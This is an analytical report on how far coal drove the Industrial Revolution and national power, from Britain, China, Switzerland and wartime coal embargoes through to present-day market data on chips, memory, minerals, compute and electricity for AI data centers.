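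In production-function terms, water was a good substitute for coal in most of Britain, but owners in the most productive district could not get more of it. They could have moved to less crowded rivers, but they would have left behind their workers, craftsmen and customers. Coal let the cluster, which had formed for other reasons, keep growing after it had used up its water.

### How much the whole economy gained

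Fernihough and O'Rourke also estimated how much of Europe's urban growth from 1750 to 1900 coal explains. They subtracted the part of each city's 1900 population that their equation attributes to coal, then compared the total growth that remained with actual growth. By this estimate, coal accounts for about 60% of the growth. The figure comes from the 2014 working paper, and the abstract of the published article gives no percentage.

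The 60% estimate is much less secure than the finding that cities near coal grew faster, because it depends on how proximity is measured. The data appendix defines proximity as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometers, so removing the coal term is the same as placing every city 10,000 kilometers from a coalfield, slightly farther than London is from Tokyo. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that β were 0.1. A city 10 kilometers from coal would have grown 26% larger than a similar city 100 kilometers away, and the calculation would remove 50% of the nearer city's population and 37% of the other's. With a constant of 1,000 instead of 10,000, the nearer city's advantage would still be 26%, but the calculation would remove only 37% and 21%.

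The calculation extends the estimated relationship well beyond the data, because no city in the sample was nearly as far from a coalfield as it assumes. Even so, assuming very distant coal may be a fair way to imagine a Europe without coal-using technology.

Growth near coal may also have come partly at the expense of other places. The county figures of Kelly and colleagues show how large this effect could be. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, wages rose by 80 to 90% in the industrializing counties and by 15 to 25% in the agricultural ones, while prices rose by about 50%. Real wages therefore rose in the north and fell in the south, and the average for England hardly changed. Lancashire's population more than quadrupled between 1761 and 1831, while that of the declining southern and eastern counties grew by a quarter to a third. Comparing only the north and south would greatly overestimate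 the gain to the country as a whole.

Wrigley assesses coal's contribution to Britain's growth by calculating how much woodland it replaced. In what he calls an organic economy, nearly all heat and power come from plants, and therefore from land. Making 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland, so people could afford only small amounts of iron. Coal removed this limit. Replacing Britain's coal with wood would have required woodland covering about a quarter of the country in 1800, and an area equal to the whole island by the 1820s. Wrigley concludes that the switch to coal was necessary but not sufficient for the Industrial Revolution.

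His calculation estimates how much land Britain would have needed at home, but not what other countries would have charged for wood or how far people could have reduced their use of fuel. Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, instead collected records of what mine operators paid landowners for the right to dig coal, along with the prices of coal and firewood. They concluded that coal output grew mainly because demand did.

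In an earlier draft of the paper, Clark and Jacks explain why these rents matter. They examined more than 200 leases from the northeast of England, and found that landowners received on average only about 10% of the price of coal at the pithead. Landowners can always leave coal in the ground and sell it later, and they will do so if

expected price next year − cost ≥ (1 + interest rate) × (price now − cost)

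If coal sells for 8 shillings a ton and costs 5 to dig, the owner makes 3 shillings a ton by selling now. At an interest rate of 4.5%, waiting a year is more profitable if the owner expects to make more than about 3.14 shillings a ton then. If owners of shallow seams had expected coal to become scarce, they would have waited unless operators offered high rents. Clark and Jacks simulated a coalfield where costs rose quickly as miners dug deeper, and got rents of 42% of the Newcastle price in the 1740s, about ten times what operators actually paid. Mine owners also tried to raise prices by paying others to keep their pits closed, which would have been unnecessary if those others had expected to gain by waiting. One group paid £300 a year for 42 years to keep a single colliery near the River Tyne out of use.

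Clark and Jacks infer that England had plenty of coal that miners could reach at little extra cost. Annual output from the northeast grew twelvefold without major advances in mining, while the real price in London nearly halved because shipping costs and taxes fell. They estimate that productivity in the northeastern mines rose by only about 0.1% a year from the 1760s to the 1860s, compared with 3.1% in cotton textiles. Rents on all English coal were 0.1–0.2% of national income, so owning the coal was worth very little.

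Clark and Jacks tried to calculate how much England would have lost without its own coal. If the coal had been in the Netherlands or Ireland, and shipping each ton to England had cost as much as shipping it from Newcastle to London, the extra transport would have cost about 3.9% of national income throughout the period. They also considered a Europe with no coal at all, where England would have burned Baltic timber instead. Their published estimate of that cost is at most 4% of national income. In the draft, they give 2% for household fuel and at least another 4% for industry if factories had burned as much as before, though they expected that iron making and similar industries would have moved abroad instead.

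The amount of wood needed makes the timber case doubtful. Households in England burned about 22 million tons of coal a year in the 1860s. By the draft's figures, growing firewood with the same energy would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all the farmland in England. Households used only about 35% of the coal, so replacing all of it would have taken roughly 70 million acres, more than the land area of Britain. Clark and Jacks calculate that forests around the Baltic and in Canada could have supplied the households. They are less sure about industry, calling their conclusion there only "an interesting suggestion".

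In *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones says he thinks these studies address the wrong question. He accepts that mining became little more productive but considers this irrelevant, because coal mattered for what it did for other industries. Brewers, potters, soap boilers, glassmakers, brickmakers and lime burners all needed cheap heat, and most of these trades were growing fast by the end of the seventeenth century. By 1800 steam engines burned only about a tenth of England's coal, and Jones calls the steam engine "the last thing that coal did for the industrial revolution, not the first". He grants that England might have imported enough firewood in the 1860s, but only because two centuries of cheap coal had already made the country rich.

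Jones's objection is strong against the productivity figures but weaker against the import calculation, which does measure what other industries would have paid without local coal. However, that calculation takes the industries and skills of the time as given. If expensive fuel had kept the metal trades small in 1700, England would have had fewer mechanics in 1790, and a comparison of fuel bills cannot include that loss. The link that Kelly and colleagues found between coal and mechanical skill supports Jones on this point. His evidence for the whole economy is weaker. He shows that energy use and income per person rose together, but this would also happen if people who grew rich for other reasons bought more coal.

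### What started the process

England had used coal on a large scale long before its economy began to grow quickly. By Wrigley's estimates, which Jones plots, coal overtook firewood as a fuel in the early seventeenth century, and its use grew by about 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800, a nearly sixtyfold increase. Clark and Jacks argue that the great expansion of the Industrial Revolution could have happened at any time before 1760 if the demand had existed. The presence of coal therefore cannot explain why industry began to grow quickly when it did.

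*Energy Transitions in the Long Run* (Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz, 2026) estimates that switching from wood to coal had raised population density in the affected English counties by about 28% by 1750, before the factories came. The paper uses county populations from 1086 to 1750. It relies on the Dissolution of the Monasteries as a reason for some counties to switch that was unrelated to how fast they were growing. When Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s, he changed who could profit from the coal under their land.

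This is compatible with Fernihough and O'Rourke's finding that coal had no effect on cities before 1750. They studied towns across Europe, most of them outside England, while Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz counted whole county populations, including villagers. Cheap fuel for heating and cooking can support more people without creating industry. In Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz's model, population growth causes the switch from wood to coal, so coal use is partly a consequence of that growth even at this early stage.

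Allen gives coal a larger part in starting industrialization. He argues that expensive labor and cheap coal guided British inventors, and that manufacturers adopted the new machines where labor and fuel prices made them profitable. The Progress Forum essay *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came* distinguishes Allen, who stresses the demand for inventions, from Mokyr and others, who stress the supply.

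An invented example shows how prices determine where a machine is worth using. Suppose a machine saves £10 of labor a year in Britain and £5 in France, where wages are lower, and burns coal costing £4 in Britain and £8 in France. Ignoring the price of the machine, a British owner gains £6 a year and a French owner loses £3. If engineers later halve the amount of coal the machine burns, the French owner gains £1. British manufacturers would therefore have adopted such machines decades before foreign manufacturers, and the improvements that made the machines better for Britain would also have ended its head start.

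Data from English counties are evidence against the half of this argument that says expensive labor made machines profitable. If it had, the high-wage south should have mechanized first, but textile mills grew in the low-wage north. *Roots of the Industrial Revolution* (2015), an earlier paper by Kelly and colleagues, had already disputed the view that high wages and cheap coal drove industrialization. It argues instead that areas with poor soil and low wages turned to manufacturing as roads, canals and coastal shipping improved, because they could now buy food from better farmland elsewhere. Where that manufacturing required precise metalwork, workers gained skills later useful for building machines.

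Allen, however, was comparing Britain with other countries, and a test within England does not settle that comparison. Kelly and colleagues address it separately. They argue that English laborers cost no more than French ones after adjusting for the English laborers' higher daily output, and that highly skilled workers cost considerably less in England than in France. If they are right, expensive labor cannot be part of Allen's explanation, though cheap coal still can.

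Mokyr holds that scarce resources influence the direction of invention but do not cause it, and that Britain's advantage lay in people who could make new machines work. France had plenty of inventors. Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool holder around 1750, some forty years before Henry Maudslay built one in England, but nobody in France developed it further. French engineering schools taught better theory than any in Britain, while British engineers learned as apprentices to other engineers. When James Watt could not make a cylinder accurate enough for his steam engine in Scotland, he moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham, though his business later still suffered from a shortage of good fitters.

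Mokyr and his co-authors treat skill as one cause among several. They also cite work that reverses their explanation by linking the spread of steam engines to later growth in skilled labor. The other causes they mention are weak guilds, a navy that bought anchors and cannon, a large middle class that bought watches, and the growth of experimental science. England's counties shared most of these conditions, including the guild laws, the navy and the scientific societies. A comparison between counties cannot measure the effects of shared conditions, so it reveals little about why Britain industrialized before France or the Netherlands.

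## Historical cases: countries without coal and countries denied it

Comparing countries can show what comparing English counties cannot, but there are few countries to compare, and they differ in many ways. China had large coalfields and industrialized late, while Switzerland had almost no coal and industrialized early. Britain lost its lead while its mines were producing more than ever. Governments have also tried several times to deny other countries coal or the machines that went with it.

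### China's distant coal

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in a 2000 book that the richest parts of China and Europe were about equally prosperous in the mid-eighteenth century. Farm laborers in the Yangzi delta, around present-day Shanghai, spent about 55% of their earnings on grain, while the English rural poor spent about 53% on basic food. Households in the delta made nearly as much cloth per person in 1750 as the English did in 1800. Both regions were approaching the limit that Wrigley described, with little land to spare for food, fuel, fiber and timber.

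Pomeranz gives two reasons why Britain got past this limit and the delta did not. Coal replaced wood, and enslaved people in the Americas grew sugar and cotton that Britain lacked the land or climate to grow. Replacing the American cotton that Britain imported in 1830 with wool would have required over 23 million acres for sheep, more than all of Britain's pasture and cropland combined.

China had plenty of coal too, but most of it lay in the north, several hundred miles overland from the delta. Chinese miners had worked these deposits when the capital and most people were closer to them, but by the eighteenth century the richest and most crowded regions were in the south. Britain's coal lay close to water, customers and skilled craftsmen.

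Pomeranz also uses geology to explain why the steam engine developed in Britain. The first engines, which pumped water out of British mines, wasted so much fuel that they were worth running only at a pit, where small coal not worth transporting was almost free. Mechanics improved them there until they were worth using elsewhere. Ventilation was a greater problem than flooding in China's largest coalfields, so mine owners there had less use for a pump. Pomeranz concluded that Britain was a "fortunate freak", as the economic historian Simon Ville recalls in *Coal was king of the Industrial Revolution*.

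If Pomeranz is right, China is a poor example of a country that had coal and failed to use it, because workshop owners in the Yangzi Delta could not get northern coal at an affordable price. The case shows that a large national reserve is of little use without cheap transport, but it does not test whether cheap, accessible coal is enough to put a country ahead.

The Netherlands is a better test, and Pomeranz's critics emphasize it. *The Great Divergence* (2002), a review in *Past and Present* of Pomeranz's book of the same name, accepts that China and Europe had similar living standards but disputes the role of coal. Pomeranz notes that coal cost little more in eighteenth-century Holland than in London, yet the Dutch did not lead the way to a coal-based economy. He attributes this to their unusual specialization in trade, finance and insurance. The reviewer thinks that with this explanation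 Pomeranz concedes that political and social conditions mattered, and criticizes him for not pursuing them.

The reviewer also doubts that a shortage of wood drove British ironmasters to coal. Charcoal prices were stable in the first half of the eighteenth century and rose in the 1750s because demand for iron suddenly jumped. Ironmasters could not pass the increase on to customers because cheap iron was arriving from Sweden and Russia, so coke became the better buy. The industry's great expansion came later, with techniques such as puddling, in which workers stirred molten iron in a coal-fired furnace to purify it. On this view, Britain used so much coal because it had learned how to use it, and no part of Asia changed its manufacturing techniques comparably between 1750 and 1850.

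The historian Peer Vries also puts skill first. According to *Peer Vries, the Great Divergence, and the California School*, he emphasizes the engineers, craftsmen and entrepreneurs who applied Newtonian science to useful machines, and sees no sign of an industrial revolution in China even in the mid-nineteenth century.

Pomeranz and his critics can both be right. He grants that coal does not explain the inventions that used it, but claims that coal was necessary for any invention to make so much difference. His critics show that having affordable coal did not make a country invent or adopt the new techniques, which is evidence that coal was not decisive.

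### Industry without coalfields

The Dutch comparison also has a weakness, because it uses London coal prices. London's coal came by sea from Newcastle and cost far more than coal near a pit, and the new cotton mills and ironworks grew up elsewhere in Britain. Dutch manufacturers who paid a little more than Londoners could afford coal, but they paid far more than manufacturers in Lancashire or Staffordshire.

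Belgium mined its own coal around Liège and Mons, and it was the first country on the Continent to industrialize after Britain. The Netherlands lagged behind well into the nineteenth century, even though one king ruled both countries from 1815 to 1830. In a 1976 book on the two countries, Mokyr attributed much of the difference to Belgium's lower wages, though coal is the obvious explanation. Wages had also been low in the English counties where textile mills grew.

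Switzerland had neither coalfields nor a coast. The estimates below, by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, measure industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set to 100. They appear in the doctoral thesis of Jeffrey Ding, who co-authored the formula for strategic assets. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021) lists the five leading countries for each year, and a dash means that a country was not among them.

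| Country | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| United States | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 |
| Belgium | 28 | 43 | 56 | 88 |
| Switzerland | 26 | 39 | 67 | 87 |
| Germany | – | – | 52 | 85 |

Belgium, which had coal, and Switzerland, which had none, were almost equally industrialized in 1860 and again in 1913. Switzerland was also ahead of Germany, which had some of the best coal in Europe. Swiss mill owners used mountain streams to power cotton spinning, and some of their workshops, such as Escher Wyss in Zurich, began to build machines for sale. Swiss firms also concentrated on watches, silk, embroidery and other goods that were valuable for their weight and took little fuel to make. Expensive coal added little to the total cost of such goods, as Mokyr calculated for Ireland. Once railways reached the country, the Swiss bought their coal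 from Germany.

Switzerland shows that a country could become rich and industrial without coal of its own by importing some and choosing industries that needed little. This was easier for a small country, which could leave steel and other heavy goods to its neighbors. Ding remarks that Switzerland would be a great power if output per person were enough to make it one.

Northern Italy had fast rivers but no coal worth mining. Water power helped only the mills beside the rivers until engineers learned to send electricity over long distances. In 1898 a power station at Paderno on the River Adda began to supply Milan, about 20 miles away, and by 1914 hydropower, which Italians called white coal, generated most of Italy's electricity. It did not replace coal in locomotives, gasworks, ships or most furnaces, and Italy still imported about 11 million tons of coal a year, nearly all of it from Britain.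 Italy never reached the top five in Bairoch's estimates.

The substitute also came more than a century after the first water-powered cotton mills in England. Coal was replaceable for many purposes over a century, but Italian manufacturers could not use the substitute in 1850 because nobody had developed it yet.

### How Britain lost its lead

British miners dug about 287 million tons of coal in 1913, more than in any year before or since. Yet between 1870 and 1913 Britain's share of the world's industrial production fell from 32% to 15%. Germany's share rose from 13% to 16%, and the American share reached 36%.

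The United States overtook Britain more completely than Germany did. American output per worker rose from 90% of the British level around 1870 to 118% around 1910, while Germany's rose only from 60% to 76%. Germany passed Britain in the total size of its economy and in output per industrial worker, but did not come close in income per person before the First World War. Ding therefore argues that historians who want to explain who took over from Britain should study the United States. However, he notes that Britain may have kept a small lead until the war in total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its labor and capital together.

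Britain's decline shows that a country with abundant coal can fall behind. It is compatible, however, with Jevons's expectation that industry would move to the country with the cheapest coal, since the United States mined more coal than Britain from about 1900. Germany is harder to fit, because its large coalfields helped make it a great industrial producer but did not make its economy as productive as Britain's.

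Ding attributes both Britain's rise and America's to diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and industries. Scholars of international relations more often credit leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries, such as British cotton or German chemicals, in which one country dominates innovation and takes the profits. According to Ding, general-purpose technologies take effect more slowly and more widely, because every industry has to change its methods before it gains much from them. In this account, the country that gains most has enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology across its industries, even if the best inventors live abroad.

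ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), an interview with Ding published by a European think tank, gives factory electricity as an example. In older factories, one steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners first used electric motors to drive groups of machines in much the same way. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let managers arrange the factory around the work. Ding says the dynamo took about four decades to affect American productivity.

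#### Three industrial revolutions

Ding thinks iron machinery was the technology that mattered in the first Industrial Revolution. Cotton grew too early to explain the timing of Britain's rise, and steam power spread too late. Textiles accounted for 15% of British patents in the period, more than any other industry, but almost half of all patents across all industries involved some kind of mechanical technology.

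Britain's rivals could read its patents, visit its workshops and buy its most famous machines, but they found it much harder to build and maintain ordinary machines in large numbers, because that skill came from practice. Ding contrasts British and French engineers. French engineering schools were better, but until the mid-1830s only a third of graduates of the most famous, the École Polytechnique, went into private business. England had just two universities until 1826. Of 498 applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850, 329 had no university education. By 1850 Britain had about 700 mechanics' institutes, which taught technical subjects to working people.

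The dates weaken part of this explanation. Most of the institutes appeared from the 1820s onward, decades after the cotton mills, and Ding says that Britain had too few good mechanics when industrialization began. The institutes may have helped Britain stay ahead, but they cannot have started its lead. Apprenticeship is a better candidate, and it fits the finding by Kelly and colleagues that counties with many mechanics trained in the 1790s industrialized most.

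For the second Industrial Revolution, from 1870 to 1914, Ding credits what contemporaries called the American system of manufactures. Workers used a sequence of machine tools, each designed for one operation, to make parts uniform enough to fit any product of the same model. The United States did not make the most advanced machine tools, but it used machine tools in more industries than any other country. American toolmakers had begun to specialize in the 1830s and 1840s, so the effect on national productivity again took about half a century.

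Germany dominated the world market for synthetic dyes, and Americans went to German universities for doctorates in chemistry. But American schools such as MIT built the new profession of chemical engineering around general processes such as crystallization, so their graduates could work in oil refining or food preservation as easily as in dyes. In Ding's account, the United States diffused chemical techniques more widely across its economy, even though Germany held the leading sector.

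Japan in the 1980s is Ding's example of a rise that stopped. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and other new industries, and in the early 1990s Japan's income per person reached about 85% of the American level. That share then fell as American businesses, including those outside the computer industry, used computers more widely.

#### Coal as a rival explanation

In the ECIPE interview, Ding argues that coal cannot have been the decisive reason Britain profited from iron machinery before other countries did. The Netherlands, and to a lesser extent France, already had cheap access to coal when the machinery began to spread through Britain, he says.

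This is evidence that coal was not enough, though Ding's thesis compares Britain mainly with France and refers readers to Mokyr for the Netherlands. The thesis also treats coal and skill as competing causes, when the English evidence suggests that coal helped to produce the skill. Dutch merchants could import coal within weeks, but not the skills built up over two hundred years of metalworking.

Ding's thesis tests two rival explanations for the American case, that foreign threats pushed countries to adopt new technology and that some types of capitalism suited it better. It does not test cheap American coal as an explanation. The United States had both the widest use of machine tools and the most coal, so we cannot tell from its rise which mattered more. Germany and Switzerland are more useful here because coal and productivity did not go together in their cases.

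#### What critics say

Four reviews of Ding's 2024 book on this theory were published with his reply in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers mostly accept that diffusion matters more than leading sectors, but they question how much the theory can predict. Drezner objects that historians can recognize a general-purpose technology afterward, while a government has to choose beforehand. He adds that if the effects take decades to appear, a shift of power starts long before politicians have reason to act. He also thinks the book ignores politics, since new technology creates losers who resist it.

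Wei and Solingen want to know in advance which schools and training systems will work, so that nobody can call a system effective merely because the technology spread. Ding admits that he does not specify this, but replies that although the form has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees, the purpose is still to widen the supply of engineers. Wei and Solingen also ask whether dependence on foreign platforms and standards can hold diffusion back. Ding's main cases offer little evidence about what happens when a supplier cuts a country off, because they concern countries that could build or buy what they needed.

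Kang thinks size explains more than diffusion does. Japan had far fewer people than the United States and could hardly have matched its total output. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to do so. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large, poor population uses up most of what it produces. The American case partly supports Kang. By 1913 the American economy was about 3.4 times the size of the British one, but output per worker was only 18% higher, so most of the difference came from scale.

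Ding applies his theory to AI by counting universities that meet a basic standard for training AI engineers. He finds 159 in the United States and 29 in China, and concludes that the United States is better placed to benefit. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and might therefore drive its own spread. If AI systems can do much of the work of adapting AI to each industry, a country with too few engineers could make up for the shortage with more compute, and compute would matter more than the history of machine tools suggests.

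### Bans on machines and craftsmen

Britain did little to keep its coal from other countries before 1914, but it did try to stop its technology from spreading. Laws barred skilled artisans from emigrating until the mid-1820s. Ding dates the ban on exporting machinery from 1780 to 1825, with an exception for steam engines. After 1825 exporters could apply for licenses to sell some kinds of machines, and Parliament removed the remaining restrictions in 1843. For most of this period, foreign manufacturers could legally buy British coal and steam engines but not British spinning machines.

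The government controlled the ports poorly. Exporters shipped some machines in parts, smugglers took others, and artisans left in large numbers, even for countries at war with Britain. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building machines for wool manufacturers at Verviers around 1799, when the town belonged to France, Britain's enemy. His son John later set up an ironworks and engineering works near Liège, which became one of the largest in Europe.

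Once a skilled person had arrived, copying a particular machine took a year or two, but spreading machinery through a whole economy took decades, with or without the ban. France was short of mechanics long after it had obtained the machines. The French government spent heavily on foreign experts and new techniques, but much of the money went to luxury and military workshops that had little contact with the rest of industry. Because the skills were slow to learn, Britain kept its lead long after its secrets had leaked.

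Britain gained little from its bans on machinery exports. British machine makers lost legal sales and lobbied for repeal, while many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the restrictions on their foreign competitors. Officials could search ships for spinning frames, but the laws failed to contain what rivals most needed, the knowledge of how to build them, because mechanics could take it abroad in their heads.

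### Coal as a weapon in two world wars

Britain had far more control over coal at sea than over machines. In 1913 it exported about 73 million tons of coal and sold another 21 million as fuel for ships. Steamers had to refuel on long voyages, and Ville describes how sailing ships carried coal to stations around the world's oceans. Britain owned many of these stations and supplied many of the others.

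During the First World War, the British government used its control of coal supplies against neutral countries. From 1915 it withheld coal from neutral ships unless their owners accepted conditions, such as refusing cargo that might reach Germany and making some voyages for the Allies. Shipowners had no quick substitute, because few ports outside Britain's reach stocked enough coal and few owners could spare the time and money to convert a ship to oil during the war. Britain gained ships and information about cargoes, and tightened its blockade of Germany.

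Norway is the clearest case of a country pressured through its coal supply. It bought most of its coal from Britain and sold copper ore to Germany. Britain stopped coal shipments in midwinter, at the end of 1916, and Norway gave way within about two months. In 1917 Norwegian shipowners agreed to put much of their fleet at Britain's service in return for guaranteed coal supplies. Norway had excellent rivers for hydropower, but its steamships and most of its railways needed coal.

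Britain could not do the same to Germany, which mined its own coal. Germany also sold coal to its neutral neighbors, which limited Britain's control over them. Switzerland depended on German coal, and in 1917 Germany demanded loans in return for continued deliveries. The Swiss sped up the electrification of their railways, using hydroelectric power in place of coal, but the change came too late for the war. Electric trains ran the length of the Gotthard route by 1922, and about three-quarters of the federal railway network was electric by 1939.

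Italy suffered a severe coal shortage in the First World War even though Britain, its main supplier, was its ally. German submarines sank coal ships, freight became very expensive, and Italian coal imports fell from about 11 million tons before the war to about 5 million in 1917. Italians made up only part of the loss by burning wood and lignite, a low-grade brown coal, and building more hydropower stations. A country could therefore run short of coal without any embargo because the route to its supplier became dangerous.

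By 1939 Italy had found another supplier, Germany, which provided most of the roughly 12 million tons of coal it imported each year. Most of that coal came by ship from Rotterdam. Italy was Germany's ally but had not yet entered the war. In November 1939 Britain began to seize German exports at sea, but it let the Italian coal ships through while it offered to supply Italy with British coal in return for arms and other goods. Mussolini refused in February 1940. Britain ended the exemption on March 1 and stopped 13 ships in the following days.

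Germany found a way around the blockade in less than two weeks. On March 13 it promised Italy about a million tons of coal a month, all by rail. Trains carried the coal through Austria and over the electrified Gotthard line in neutral Switzerland, and for the next two years deliveries came fairly close to the promised amount. This put a heavy load on German railways, which helped Britain. But Britain lost most of the influence that coal could have given it in Rome, and Italy now depended on Germany alone for coal. Mussolini declared war on Britain and France on June 10. The blockade did not cause his decision, since he had signed an alliance with Hitler a year earlier and had his own reasons to fight, but it removed one reason to delay.

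## Market data on chips and electricity for AI

Britain could pressure Norway with coal alone, but an AI data center depends on many suppliers in several countries. The table is ordered by stage, from a chip's design to the data center where it runs.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Where control lies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 60% of the world's AI compute; Google and Amazon, much of the rest | United States |
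| Fabrication | TSMC, 72.5% of contract chipmaking (second quarter of 2026) and almost every leading AI chip | Taiwan |
| Lithography for the most advanced chips | ASML, the only maker of the machines | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (second quarter of 2026) | South Korea, United States |
| Critical minerals | China, the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals (2025) | China |
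| Data centers | United States 72%, China about 10% of AI compute installed since 2022 (October 2026) | United States |
| Electricity | China, enough for 280 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, over twice the American figure (forecast of August 2026) | China |

### Making the chip

Customers have the most choice at the design stage. The figure for Nvidia's share comes from Stanford HAI's annual survey, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Google and Amazon also design their own chips. According to *AI chips*, a running data collection by the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. A year at that rate would come to about a third of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Google could therefore manage without Nvidia, but a government that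 wanted to avoid American designers altogether would have to turn to Huawei.

Most chip designers own no factories and hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC had a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's leading foundry, had 5.4% in the same ranking (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多!全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). These shares include revenue from chips of every kind, including old designs, so they understate TSMC's lead in advanced ones. TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometers is more than 11 times what Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nanometers, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). Smaller nanometer labels indicate denser circuits. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's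 chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that TSMC has become more open about the bargaining power its lead gives it over customers.

TSMC in turn depends on ASML, whose extreme ultraviolet machines print the finest circuits. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses an older generation. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI doubts that China will have advanced lithography machines of its own before 2030.

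An AI chip does its arithmetic on one piece of silicon and fetches data from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The ranking of the three big HBM makers changes quickly. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix at 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 50% in the second. For the third quarter, the brokerage Bernstein estimated from South Korean export statistics that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). This competition did not help countries that could not buy from either South Korea or the United States. Companies can lose their lead in one stage of the supply chain while their governments, acting together, keep control of it.

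Huawei has partly worked around the shortage. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, half use a slower but more available kind of memory. Huawei intends these chips for the part of inference in which a model reads the user's request, which depends less on fast memory. They move data to and from memory half as fast as Huawei's best chip of 2025.

The United States alone controls less of the chip supply chain than its lead in AI suggests. Goujon and colleagues turn market shares into a score from 0 to 4 for each layer of the industry. In semiconductors, the United States scores 0.7, China 0.6, and America's partners together 2.5. The score understates the American position because it leaves out chip design, where American companies are strongest. But the United States still needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate, willingly or not, to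 cut off a rival.

### China's hold on minerals

China has its own chokepoints in the materials that chips and data centers need. Germanium, a by-product of zinc, goes into the cores of optical fibers, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fiber as an ordinary server rack. China produced about 79% of the world's germanium in 2024. It had restricted germanium exports in 2023 in response to American chip controls, and Goujon and colleagues think a shortage could stall data center construction.

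Rare earths affect more industries, because magnets containing them are used in chipmaking machines, cars and robots. In October 2025 China announced that it would require licenses for trade anywhere in the world in goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths found in nearly all such magnets. It then postponed the rule for a year under a trade truce with the United States. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce the rule everywhere, but think that threatening to enforce it against chosen targets might be enough to win concessions.

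Clayton and colleagues argue that power rises steeply near complete control, which helps to compare these threats. At an elasticity of 2, a buyer that loses suppliers with 79% of its spending can still buy about a fifth as much for the same money, while a buyer that loses TSMC can get almost no leading AI chips. Shares of production only approximate shares of spending, but by this estimate China's control over germanium is weaker than Taiwan's over advanced chips. China's control could still last for years, since a new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to open.

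Geology explains only part of China's position. Chinese factories use more than half of the world's copper, lithium and magnet rare earths, so refineries in China have customers nearby, and refiners elsewhere struggle to reach the same scale. Other countries could build refineries if they were willing to pay higher prices for years. An embargo would slow American construction without giving China any more AI chips.

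### Where the compute is

According to Epoch AI's figures, the most-quoted for compute by country, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the underlying data, which consist of public information on more than 500 systems. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data cover few Chinese systems and little is public about the rest.

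Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on chips instead of clusters. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, it finds that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The earlier figure for China came from a different method, so the two do not show that China's share fell between 2025 and 2026. Customs records can also miss smuggled chips. But the two independent methods both put the American share at nearly three-quarters.

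Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Goujon and colleagues calculate that American companies spent five times as much on data centers as Chinese companies did in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

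Europe has even less compute than China. The European Union has under 5% of the world's total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Europe's major reported AI data centers together have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic.

### Whether electricity plays the part of coal

If electricity had coal's economic effect as well as its physical role, companies would build data centers where power is cheap. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested this by comparing the value of their model data center in ten countries, not including China. They counted its revenues, costs and taxes over twelve years, plus what it would be worth afterward. The table shows how much various changes would reduce the American center's value of roughly $10 billion.

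| Change to the American data center | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Electricity costs 50% more | $221 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Loses typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, of which buyers bear 60% | $172 million |

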